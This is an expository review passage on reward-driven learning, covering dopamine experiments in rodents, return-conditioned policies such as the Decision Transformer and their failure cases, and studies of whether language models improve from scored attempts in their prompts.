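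Training may also reduce the need for dopamine. *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning* describes mice that had learned to turn left in a maze for food. The experimenters then moved the food to the right. Silencing dopamine cells in the substantia nigra, a neighbouring part of the midbrain, impaired the first reversal within a session, and the mice were less likely to repeat a right turn that had just been rewarded. They handled later reversals normally despite the silencing, as expected if they had begun to recognize the change from its outcomes. But these were different cells from those in the Oxford study, so training may not be the whole explanation.

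Even when dopamine stimulation is the only reward, mice may rely on other evidence when choosing what to do. Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, trained mice to turn a wheel left or right. One direction produced a tone on 70% of trials and the other on 10%, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. After the tone, a mouse could lick a dry spout to receive one second of dopamine stimulation, but sometimes it didn't. Its next choice and the delay before that choice were much the same either way.

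That comparison is open to bias because the mice decided when to lick. For a stronger test, Pan-Vazquez and colleagues gave another group the tone and the stimulation at the same time, without requiring a lick. When they removed the tone but kept the stimulation, the mice performed much worse. The researchers conclude that dopamine had made the tone valuable and that the mice were working for the tone. Pan, Coddington and Dudman (2021) had similarly found that stimulation at the time of reward could keep animals seeking reward, but that stimulation did not work as an informative cue when it replaced a sensory one.

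Two rat experiments remain harder to explain. In Stopper's experiment, rats changed their preference even though they could taste the pellets. *Optogenetic activation of mesencephalic projections to the nucleus accumbens shell* reports that stimulating the midbrain's inputs to part of the accumbens disrupted learning from missed rewards. In both experiments the rats chose between levers, so the stimulation may have directly reinforced the last press.

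### Slow learning and fast adaptation in the orbitofrontal cortex

In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tested whether slow learning and fast adaptation rely on different mechanisms. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. Mice licked one of two spouts for water. On each trial, the chances of a spout receiving a new drop were either 60% for the better spout and 10% for the other, or 52.5% and 17.5%. The better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice learned to base their choices on recent rewards.

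To interfere with slow learning, the researchers used light to block an enzyme that cells need for strengthening their connections. To interfere with fast adaptation, they silenced the region between trials by exciting its inhibitory cells.

| Manipulation | Mice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block changes in connections after every choice for 30 training sessions | 5, with 5 controls | Slower learning. Choice of the better side matched controls in the early sessions (P = 0.95) but was worse in the middle (P = 0.00002) and late sessions (P = 0.000005) |
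| Block changes in connections in experts, on alternate sessions | 5 | No detectable change in performance or in the use of recent rewards |
| Silence activity in experts, on about 13% of trials | 6, with 5 controls | Use of recent rewards largely disappeared (P = 0.0008) |

This is what the theory predicts, and the second row is the closest any of these experiments comes to the frozen-weight test. The freeze was only partial because the light blocked one type of change in one region. Fast learning in experts might still depend on changes to connections elsewhere.

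The silencing result also complicates the idea that orbitofrontal activity stores recent rewards. Silencing mainly affected the next choice, and the mice largely recovered their use of past rewards on later trials. Several seconds of silence should have erased the information if it had existed only in that activity, so some other region probably kept a copy. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) reached the conclusion in their title, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, from work in rats. But Hattori and colleagues found that silencing the region only in the two seconds or so before a choice was enough to weaken the effect of past rewards.

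Neither manipulation involved dopamine, so the study shows that slow learning requires changes in orbitofrontal connections but does not show that dopamine directs those changes.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) followed prefrontal activity in four rats as they learned a new rule. The rats searched for food in a maze with three patches, each with two ports. Alternating between the ports in one patch cut their chance of reward by 80% on each return, and leaving for another patch restored it. At first the rats usually stayed until a patch ran low. Within a week they often left straight after a reward and came back once the patch had recovered.

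The researchers decoded from prefrontal activity how strongly each rat favoured leaving its current patch. Early on, a reward weakened this preference. Later the preference grew even after a reward, as if the rat expected the patch to run out. In three of the four rats, it also came to fall more sharply when the rat returned to a rested patch, before any food had arrived. This fits the theory's claim that slow learning alters how prefrontal activity responds to reward. But the researchers did not examine or block changes in connections, so the study can't show what caused the new activity.

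Other work suggests that the cortex does not handle fast adaptation alone. In *Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall*, mice learned to reach for a reward after a cue. They needed activity in part of the striatum just after each reach to adjust their behaviour, but not to perform what they had already learned. Dopamine in that region rose after a success and dipped after a failure. This looks more like the standard account, at least while an animal is still learning a task.

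There is also causal evidence that dopamine drives slow learning, but it comes from the striatum. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports that dopamine in the outer part of the striatum helps drive learning in a visual task. None of these experiments disrupted dopamine bursts while animals first learned a two-step task, which is the more direct test that Wang and colleagues had proposed.

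## Policies told what return to aim for

The recurrent agents and the mice learned about a reward only after it had arrived. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving a network a target instead, through commands such as "get this much reward within this much time". His method predicts an action from a situation and a desired reward, whereas ordinary methods predict reward from a situation and an action. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed a very similar method at about the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*.

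### Imitating the past, labelled with its results

Suppose that a clumsy player presses a button and goes on to collect 2 points. This is a poor example of how to win, but a good example of how to get 2 points. The training program therefore labels each recorded action with the return-to-go that followed it, gₜ, and adjusts the network to make that action more probable given the label:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, gₜ; θ)

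This is supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce known answers. The return is only an input. It does not scale the update as it does in the policy gradient, so good and bad episodes count equally.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the result with a tiny environment. From the starting state, action a₂ gives 1 point and ends the episode. Action a₁ gives 2 points but leads to a state where the only move costs a point. The right response to "2 points in one step" is a₁, and to "1 point in one step" it is a₂. For "1 point in two steps" it is a₁ again. With a larger log, the ideal policy chooses each action as often as it began a matching stretch of play:

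π(a | s, g, h) = N(a, s, g, h) / N(s, g, h)

Here N(s, g, h) counts the recorded stretches that start in state s, last h steps and earn g, and N(a, s, g, h) counts how many of those begin with action a. The network approximates the ratio of the second count to the first, and it can generalize to commands that match no recorded stretch. Schmidhuber points out that an episode of 1,000 steps contains about half a million stretches.

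To improve, the agent needs targets higher than the returns it usually gets. Srivastava and colleagues begin with random play and keep the best episodes. They then choose new targets between the average return of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it, let the agent play with those targets, and train it again on the results.

Both groups found that the network tended to underuse the target when it was just another input alongside the observations. They got better results when the target multiplied activations inside the network or, in some of Srivastava's versions, generated some of its weights.

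### Tracing the target through an episode

In Srivastava's version, the target falls by each reward received. With a starting target of 10, an episode might go like this:

| Step | Target the network receives | Reward that follows | Remaining target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The 6 at the second step is a target that also depends on the first reward, since it would have been 9 if that reward had been 1. A network without memory can't work out the first reward from the 6, because it would receive the same number if the operator had asked for 6 at the start.

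*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, which takes a sequence of items and learns which earlier ones matter for the next output. Its input is the most recent steps, typically 30 in the Atari games, each given as a return-to-go (the reward still to be earned), a state and an action. It learns to predict only the actions. If the return-to-go falls from 10 to 6, both numbers are in the input, so the network could work out that it has just earned 4.

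Kumar and colleagues' simplest version draws one target per episode and leaves it unchanged, so the input carries no information about the rewards received along the way. Srivastava and colleagues point out that this creates a mismatch between training and run time. If every step earns a point, states late in an episode appear in training with small returns-to-go, but at run time they come with the full original target. If each reward is instead subtracted from the target, a penalty raises the target. In a lunar landing game this could push the target above any achievable return, so Srivastava and colleagues capped it.

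### Early results

These methods attracted interest because they were simple and still performed well. Srivastava's agents beat two standard algorithms at dodging fireballs in a video game and learned to land the spacecraft, though one of those algorithms landed it better. They learned slowly when balancing a double pendulum. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each episode, the standard algorithms mostly became unstable or failed, while the upside-down agents kept much of their performance.

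Kumar and colleagues' best version scored 238 in the landing game, where 200 counts as success. Its target was the advantage, which is the return minus a critic's estimate of the expected return, so it partly went back to older methods. They acknowledged that their method still performed worse than the best algorithms of the time.

The Decision Transformer learned from fixed logs, without playing. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, it scored 268 at Breakout, compared with 211 for conservative Q-learning, a leading method that estimates values. The Decision Transformer was slightly behind at Pong and far behind at Qbert, where it scored 15 and conservative Q-learning scored 104. On simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 is expert level, it averaged 75, compared with 64 for conservative Q-learning.

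Chen and colleagues also tested whether setting a target return does more than select good episodes to copy. In a set of simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, a network that imitated only the best 10% of the logged data averaged 56.7, and the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. In the Atari games, where data was scarce, imitating the best 10% worked badly. The Decision Transformer seems to have done better there because it also learned from poor episodes.

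### The gamble

Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble, which yields 10 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and a safe option that always yields 3. The gamble averages 1 point. The log contains both choices equally often. An operator who wants the best result asks for a return of 10.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the policy that a perfect learner would acquire from unlimited data. If β(a | s) is the frequency of each action in the log,

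π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

For a target of 10, the probability of choosing the gamble is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05, which is 1. The safe option has never produced a 10, so the probability of choosing it is 0. The agent therefore always gambles and earns 1 point on average. More data or a larger network would not help, because every 10 in the log came from a gamble and the formula does not account for how many other gambles produced nothing.

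In this case the operator can set a target return of 3 and the agent will achieve it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that sometimes no target produces the best behavior. Suppose that two buttons each pay 1 or 0. The good one pays 1 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, but the players in the training log pressed the good one only 10% of the time. An agent given a target of 1 presses each button half the time, because each produced the same share of the log's payoffs of 1 (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). It earns 0.5 on average when it could earn 0.9, and a target of 0 would be worse.

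### Conditions for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a bound on the shortfall. Let α be the probability that play in the log earns exactly the target, ε the largest probability that an action has something other than its usual result, and H the number of steps, with each reward between 0 and 1. Then

target − average return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

provided that the target falls by each reward received, as it does with subtraction. If nothing in the environment is random after the start, ε is 0 and the agent gets what the operator asks for. If that is also the best possible return, it plays optimally. For the gamble, with payouts divided by 10, ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1. The bound is 2.2, which is no guarantee at all when returns can't exceed 1. The actual shortfall is 0.9.

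The log must also contain the target return, which can take many episodes even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example that needs on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes for a game of H steps, or ten billion for 20 steps. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, in practice, performance followed the target up to about the best return in the log and fell sharply for higher targets. However, Chen and colleagues found some games, such as Seaquest, where a target above the best recorded return still raised the score.

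These policies also often can't combine the good parts of different episodes, which is called stitching. Suppose that episodes starting in room A either ended at once with 2 points or passed through room B and ended with 1, while other episodes started in B and ended with 5. A method that learns values can learn that going from A to B is worth 5. A return-conditioned policy has no training example of an episode that started in A and scored 5, and if the operator asks for 2, it stays out of B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats this as the central limitation of the Decision Transformer and describes variants designed to overcome it.

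Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that such a policy can reliably reach a goal if and only if knowing that an episode reached it reveals nothing extra about how the environment responded to each action. The gamble fails this test because it wins 10% of the time overall but 100% of the time in episodes that returned 10.

Their remedy is to sort the recorded episodes into groups that reflect the player's choices but give no help in predicting chance events. They then replace each episode's return with its group's average. In the example, every gamble gets the label 1 and every safe choice the label 3, so no episode suggests that gambling is the way to get 10. The researchers tried this on three games with random outcomes, scaled so that the best possible average is 1:

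| Game | Decision Transformer with ordinary returns | With group averages |
|---|---|---|
| A gambling task | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Schmidhuber suggested using expected rewards as commands in random environments, and acknowledged that this brings back central parts of traditional reinforcement learning. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) similarly adds a critic, which pushes the policy towards actions whose average return matches the target.

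These results mostly concern a single round of training on a fixed log. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the agent keeps retraining on its own play. It proves that the agent converges to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments. In slightly random environments, the agent stays close to optimal under extra conditions, such as having only one optimal policy, or if it always mixes in some random actions. In other environments, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can abruptly change how well the agent meets its commands. The proofs cover finite environments with unlimited data and no approximation by neural networks.

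### What imitating success improves

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks what these methods do achieve when they miss the optimum. He analyses a simpler recipe, which is to keep the episodes that succeeded and imitate them. Developers of language models use it when they train a model on its own correct answers. Russo proves that exact imitation of success never lowers the success rate. In a one-step choice, the relative gain is

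(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / average success rate)²

with each action counted as often as the original policy chose it. If two buttons succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the player presses them equally, this is only 0.0001. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to always pressing the better button.

This guarantee is consistent with the gamble because asking for 10 changes the definition of success. To apply the theorem to points, Russo labels each episode a success with a probability proportional to its return. In our example, a return of 10 always counts as a success and a return of 3 counts 30% of the time. Gambles then succeed 10% of the time and safe choices 30%, so safe choices make up three quarters of the successes. The new policy earns 2.5 points instead of 2, a gain of 25%, as the formula predicts.

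We can compare this with other ways of choosing what to imitate from the same log:

| What the policy imitates | Probability of the safe option | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log | 50% | 2 |
| Returns of exactly 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Returns of exactly 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Returns of exactly 10 | 0% | 1 |
| Successes labelled in proportion to return | 75% | 2.5 |
| Returns of at least 3 | 91% | 2.8 |
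| Returns above 3 | 0% | 1 |

A threshold of 3 does better than the proportional labels, while anything higher does worse than copying the whole log. Russo found the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 options. Raising the threshold helped at first, but raising it too far favoured options with volatile rewards over the one with the best average.

### Is a higher target like stronger motivation?

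A target return easily passes the frozen-weight test. When Srivastava and colleagues gave a trained landing agent a range of targets, the correlation between the return they requested and the average return it obtained was about 0.98. Chen and colleagues found that requested and obtained returns matched almost perfectly for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner rewarded mainly for forward speed, so a higher target makes it run faster.

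But the runner speeds up because the fast episodes in its log had high returns. In a task where slow, careful movement earned more, a higher target would slow the agent down. In the gamble, targets of 0 and 10 produce the same behaviour.

Low targets make the difference between a target return and motivation clearer. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues trained an agent on six buttons that paid 1 to 6 points. When they asked for exactly 2, it pressed the second button, though the sixth was just as easy to press. In the landing game, a crash costs 100 points, so crashing is one way to obey a request for a low return. Rats with little dopamine, by contrast, make less effort to get food but do not aim for a small meal. Ashley and colleagues could also ask for "more than" a given amount, which removes the upper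 limit, but the agent had to learn the meaning of that command too.

The target also comes from outside the policy. Ashley and colleagues describe upside-down reinforcement learning as a division between a manager, which issues commands, and a worker, which carries them out. The manager need not be a person, since Srivastava's program sets targets from recent results during training. In a simple route-finding task, Chen and colleagues had the network predict possible returns, with a built-in bias towards the highest. That agent sets its own target from what it has learned to expect, so it is more like an animal in this respect. In a game with the gamble, though, the same bias would lead it to choose 10.

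### The shrinking target and satiety

A target that falls with each reward is a little like an appetite that fades during a meal, but the two differ once the target reaches zero. Suppose the agent plays two rounds of the gamble with a target of 10 and wins the first, which leaves a target of 0. The safe option always gives 3 points, never 0, so the agent gambles again. A full animal might ignore food, but this agent prefers the option that is likely to give it nothing. Unlike hunger, the target also doesn't grow back with time.

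A commanded return may affect pace in the opposite way from recent reward in animals. Berke's rats, for example, began trials sooner when recent trials had yielded more reward. An agent told to get 10 points in 10 steps must average 1 point per step. If it has only 2 points halfway through, it must average 1.6 over the remaining steps, but if it has 8, it needs only 0.4. Where faster play scores more points, the agent should therefore speed up after poor results and slow down after good ones.

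The target also differs from a value signal, which changes with the agent's prospects. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a door at the end, but only if it had picked up a key at the start. The target stays at 1 throughout, even if the agent has left the key behind and can no longer succeed. The researchers trained another version to predict the return instead of receiving it, and its estimate changed as the agent picked up the key or reached the door. With discounting, value also rises as a reward gets closer, which is one explanation of dopamine ramps. The target stays level until the reward arrives and then drops.

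### Weights on several rewards

A different kind of input tells the agent how much each type of reward is worth. One method, successor features, stores separate predictions of how much of each type will follow an action. We can write these predictions as a list ψ(s, a) and the current worth of each type as a list of reward weights w. These reward weights are inputs, and changing them leaves the network's stored weights alone. The value of an action is then

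Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

which means multiplying each predicted amount by its reward weight and adding the results. Suppose that an agent has learned that the left path leads to 4 units of food and 1 of water, and the right path to 1 of food and 3 of water:

| State | Reward weights (food, water) | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 1, 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Thirsty | 0.2, 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

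When the agent becomes thirsty, it switches to the right-hand path without retraining or another visit. An agent that had stored only the values 4.2 and 1.6 would keep going left until new experience changed them. A reward weight can also change sign, so an agent that had predicted salt separately could start approaching a salt cue as soon as it needed salt, as the rats in the Dead Sea experiment did.

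Reward weights can alter vigor too, if the agent predicts effort. Suppose a gentle press brings 2 units of food for 1 unit of effort, a hard press brings 3 units of food for 3 of effort, and effort always has a weight of −1. When food has a weight of 1, the gentle press is worth 1 and the hard press 0. When hunger raises the weight of food to 3, the gentle press is worth 5 and the hard press 6, so the agent presses harder. This is close to the levodopa experiment's conclusion that dopamine affects how much effort a given reward is worth. Because ψ predicts averages, a higher weight on points would never make the agent prefer the gamble to the safe 3.

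The predictions in ψ depend on how the agent behaved when it learned them. If the agent always walked past a water tank while hungry, its predictions for that path will include no water from the tank, so it will not immediately go there when thirsty. Designers can reduce this problem by storing predictions for several policies and using whichever gives the highest value. They must also decide where the reward weights come from. An operator could set them by hand, or a robot could set the weight on charging from its own battery gauge, using a rule that the designer writes or the robot learns.

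## Transformers and language models that read their past scores

A transformer can receive a record of its past actions and the rewards that followed, much as the recurrent agents of 2016 did, instead of a return target, which specifies the future reward to aim for. Researchers have trained networks to improve from such records. Language models can also read them without special training, but researchers disagree about whether the scores make much difference.

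### Imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to copy other agents while those agents were still learning. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy episodes to skilled play. The transformer then learned to predict each action from everything that came before it:

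L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

Here oₜ is the current observation and hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards.

Suppose a learner in the two-button game starts by pressing both buttons, gets most of its points from the right one and gradually settles on it. A network could predict many of these presses by assuming that the learner will keep doing what it did before, but to predict the gradual change, it has to use the rewards that caused it. If a network that has learned to do this is given its own history instead of another agent's, it will predict the actions of a learner that is improving, and those predictions become its own choices.

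Reward trained the agents whose histories this transformer copied, and it appears in those histories as data. As with the return-conditioned policies, reward does not scale the transformer's updates. If the histories had come from learners that sought low scores, the same loss would have produced a transformer that lowered its own score over time.

At test time, Laskin and colleagues froze the network's weights and started it on new tasks with an empty history. In one task, the agent had 20 moves to find an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 room and observed only its own coordinates. In another, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. This second task had 6,561 possible versions, and the network had trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. The network improved from episode to episode in both tasks and ended up about as good as RL². In a three-dimensional maze with images as input,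 it came within 13% of RL².

A second transformer was trained in the same way, but only on the play of experts that had already finished learning, so its data contained no examples of learning to copy. It failed to explore or improve in most of these tasks. The history also had to be long enough to show learning, and near-optimal results required two to four episodes.

The transformer could improve faster than the learners whose histories it was trained on. When the researchers kept only every tenth episode of a learner's history, each episode in the data was a larger improvement on the one before, and the transformer learned to improve at that faster pace.

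One of their tests resembles the swap of hearts and traps on which the standard recurrent agent of Kirsch and colleagues failed. In a ten-armed bandit, the better arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time during training and even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. RL² did well only under the training conditions. The distilled network did nearly as well in the test as UCB, the algorithm it had copied, perhaps because UCB has no built-in preference for odd arms and its histories show it choosing arms based on their past payouts.

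### Trained systems since then

The computation a transformer needs to process a sequence grows with the square of the sequence's length, which makes long histories hard to use. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) uses one transformer to compress old experience into a memory of fixed size and another to choose actions from that memory and the most recent steps. This matches the final performance of ordinary Algorithm Distillation with a much shorter context. A related method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, trains a network to predict the best action from a sample of past experience, so its training data must include the best actions. *Vintix II* (2026) extends this method to continuous control across several domains, and its network adapts to tasks that were not in its training data.

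Other designers have put reward back into the training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, point out that a pure imitator inherits the faults of the play it copies. Their transformer also learns two estimates of value: Q(s, a) for an action and V(s) for a situation. Each recorded action then counts in the policy's training with the weight

exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

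With λ at 1, an action worth one point more than expected has a weight of 2.7, and an action worth one point less has a weight of 0.37. Reward therefore affects the updates through the value estimates, as in an actor-critic method. At run time, the network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a summary of its recent observations, actions and rewards. A separate network, trained only to predict the next reward and state, produces that summary.

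In all these systems, using the rewards in its context helped the network meet its training objective. Language models learn mostly from text, which may not teach them how to use a list of scored attempts in a prompt.

### Scores in a language model's prompt

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can improve from scores alone. The model attempts a task, receives a score, and tries again with all its earlier attempts in the prompt, each followed by the word "Reward" and its score. The model is told to produce something completely different from its earlier attempts on one try and something that will score higher on the next. In a second version, the model chooses between these two options.

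In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, it can combine 4, 4, 6 and 8 as (6 − 4) × (4 + 8). GPT-4.1 played the game and also provided the rewards, scoring each step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. In ScienceWorld, a text game with 30 kinds of school science experiment, GPT-4.1 mini typed commands such as "activate stove" and the game itself awarded points.

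The researchers compared their method with three others. Best-of-N makes many independent attempts and keeps the best. In Self-Refine and Reflexion, the model writes comments on its attempts and reads them before trying again. The results in the table are for the best attempt so far on each problem.

| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored attempts, alternating instruction | 90% | 88 |
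| Scored attempts, model chooses | 84% | 87 |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |

In a separate evaluation of creative writing, the method's texts also beat Reflexion's 59% of the time and Best-of-N's 94% of the time. In competition mathematics, the method raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 23% to 47% on one contest and from 9% to 33% on another. When the same model first reasoned at length, however, Self-Refine did slightly better on the first contest.

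These comparisons show that a record of scored attempts is useful, but they don't separate the effect of the scores from that of the attempts. To test the scores, Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, and performance fell. They also removed the rewards and asked only for something different each time, which did much worse than the full method. But the zeros also suggest that every attempt was worthless, including the good ones, and the second test changes the instruction as well as the reward. The researchers did not try reversing the rewards.

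Their best evidence for learning from scores comes from a task where the model couldn't have known the answer. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the model reproduced. After 200 rounds the model reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.46 for Reflexion. This measure does not penalize extra words, so longer abstracts may account for some of the gain. But if the model wrote more because longer attempts had scored higher, that would also be a response to reward.

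### The same attempts with false scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, kept the attempts and changed the scores. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of Python programming problems, in which the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. In the first experiment Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights, built up a record of its own attempts under four conditions:

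1. Each attempt had its true reward.
2. Each reward r became r_max + r_min − r, so that the best attempt had the lowest score and the worst had the highest.
3. Each attempt had a random reward.
4. The attempts had no rewards.

The model clearly improved over independent attempts in all four conditions, and by similar amounts. On the programming problems, exactly reversed rewards hurt performance slightly. True rewards beat random or missing ones there by at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance could explain each of those differences. A moderate benefit from true rewards is still possible, since the widest confidence interval extends to 0.13.

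One weakness of this experiment is that the model wrote its later attempts after reading different scores, so the records differed in their attempts as well as their rewards. To fix this, Kwon and colleagues drew five attempts at each programming problem in advance and used the same five in every condition. They tested six models on 30 problems from each of the two sets, giving 360 model-problem pairs. They counted a pair as reward-sensitive if true rewards beat random rewards, reversed rewards and no record at all.

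Only 14 of the 360 pairs met this standard. In another 133, the record helped, but true rewards did no better than at least one of the false versions. In the remaining 213, the record did not help. The 14 are therefore about 10% of the 147 pairs in which the record helped. This percentage may slightly understate the effect of reward, because ties counted against it and a problem that a model always solves will produce ties.

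### How strongly a score affects repetition

The researchers also measured how likely the model was to repeat an attempt. If reward works in a prompt as it does in training, a high score should make the model more likely to produce the same program again and a low score less likely. They put ten attempts in the prompt and calculated, for one attempt τ among them,

Δ(τ) = log π(τ | all ten attempts) − log π(τ | the other nine)

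averaged over the words and symbols of the program. A value of 0.416 means that the presence of the attempt made each symbol in it about 52% more probable. They also sampled 500 new programs per condition and counted how many matched the attempt.

| Prompt | Δ, worst attempt | Δ, best attempt | Repeats of worst | Repeats of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
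| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| True rewards, except that this attempt's is reversed | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

All the changes are in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, so the scores do affect the model's output. But the largest change from the version without rewards is 0.474 − 0.416 = 0.058, which is 14% of the effect of showing the worst attempt without its reward (0.416).

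The 14% figure depends on which rows are compared. The second row also omits the rewards for the other nine attempts, whereas the last two rows differ in a single number. Between those two, the worst attempt's Δ changes by 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing that attempt. For the best attempt, the rate of actual repeats rose by 0.7 percentage points when the model saw the attempt and by another 1.2 when the attempt had its true score. An appendix to the paper gives 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the reversed score, so these small rates are somewhat uncertain. The effect of reward looks weak on all of these measures, though 14% may understate it.

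Other features of the prompt mattered more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its repeat rate from 3.0% to 13.2%. With true rewards, about 30% of new programs matched one of the ten attempts, and this share fell only to about 27% when every score was zero. An instruction to try something different hardly changed this share.

The earlier attempts did not have to be correct. When Kwon and colleagues scrambled the lines of earlier programs, or spliced two programs together so that most of the results would not run, the model did as well as with the originals. When they gave it attempts at a different problem, its score halved. They conclude that the model mostly imitates, and that earlier attempts help by showing what a relevant answer looks like.

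### What could explain the disagreement

Both studies found that models do better when the prompt includes their earlier attempts. Their findings differ on what the scores add, partly because the studies used different controls. Song and colleagues set every score to zero, which is a different intervention from deleting or reversing the scores.

The task probably matters more. A model that reads a program can often judge whether it is right, and a ScienceWorld record includes the game's replies, such as a message that the sink is now on, so scores add little in either case. But for an unseen abstract, the score is the only clue to which of the model's guesses was close.

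Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, studied another task of that kind. A model sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories. After each guess, it receives a sentence stating whether the guess was right, but never the correct category after a mistake. With the researchers' best method, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6% to 72%. When they removed or inverted the feedback, the improvement almost disappeared, although the model still had its earlier guesses. This model is smaller than the one in most of Kwon's experiments, so a small model can use feedback when it has no other information to rely on.

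However, the best method kept only the correct guesses in the prompt. Every guess then came with the same praise, so the praise could not help the model choose among them. Reward worked through the program that chose which guesses went into the prompt, which is close to the imitation of successes that Russo analysed. The simplest method failed when the prompt also included wrong guesses. A version that showed the model a random sample of its past guesses still learned something from a mixture of right and wrong ones, but not when the feedback was inverted. The difference between those two results must have come from how the model used the feedback.

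The form of the feedback also seems to matter. Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with four verdicts from "failure" to "success". Reversing the verdicts reduced performance, whereas reversing the numbers had made no clear difference. Monea and colleagues gave feedback in sentences throughout. Instructions seem less important. Song and colleagues got equally good results when they always asked for a higher score, and Kwon and colleagues already instructed the model to imitate episodes with high returns in their ScienceWorld prompt.

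The effect of model size is harder to assess. Monea and colleagues found that learning from feedback improved with size between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models, from Qwen-3-4B to GPT-5-mini, and none with more than 100 billion weights. Their results show no sign of a trend within that range, since GPT-5-mini was sensitive to reward on 2 of 60 problems, the same as Qwen-3-4B. But Song's main results come from GPT-4.1, and nobody has run Kwon's fixed-record test on that model. Running the unseen-abstract task with reversed scores on both large and small models would settle much of the dispute.

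None of this contradicts the Algorithm Distillation results. Its transformer learned from histories in which rewards preceded changes in behaviour, and Kwon and colleagues explicitly exclude such specially trained networks from their conclusions.

### Signals that resemble prediction errors

Evidence from inside the networks suggests that language models process the scores more than the scores' weak effect on behaviour would indicate. Song and colleagues kept the same attempts in the prompt, labelled each at random with a reward of 1 or 10, and measured how much attention Qwen3-32B gave to each attempt. Attention is how a transformer draws on earlier parts of its input, and each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel. The label made a statistically significant difference in 597 of 2,048 heads, against about 102 expected by chance. Of those 597, 249 attended more to attempts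 with high rewards and 348 more to those with low ones. The experiment did not measure whether the labels changed the next answer.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal like the reward prediction error. They gave Llama 3 70B a small text game in which the model goes left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chooses left or right again and gets points. Over 30 episodes it often found the best route, while the 8-billion-weight version stayed near chance. A standard algorithm that learns from prediction errors described the larger model's choices better than one based only on immediate reward.

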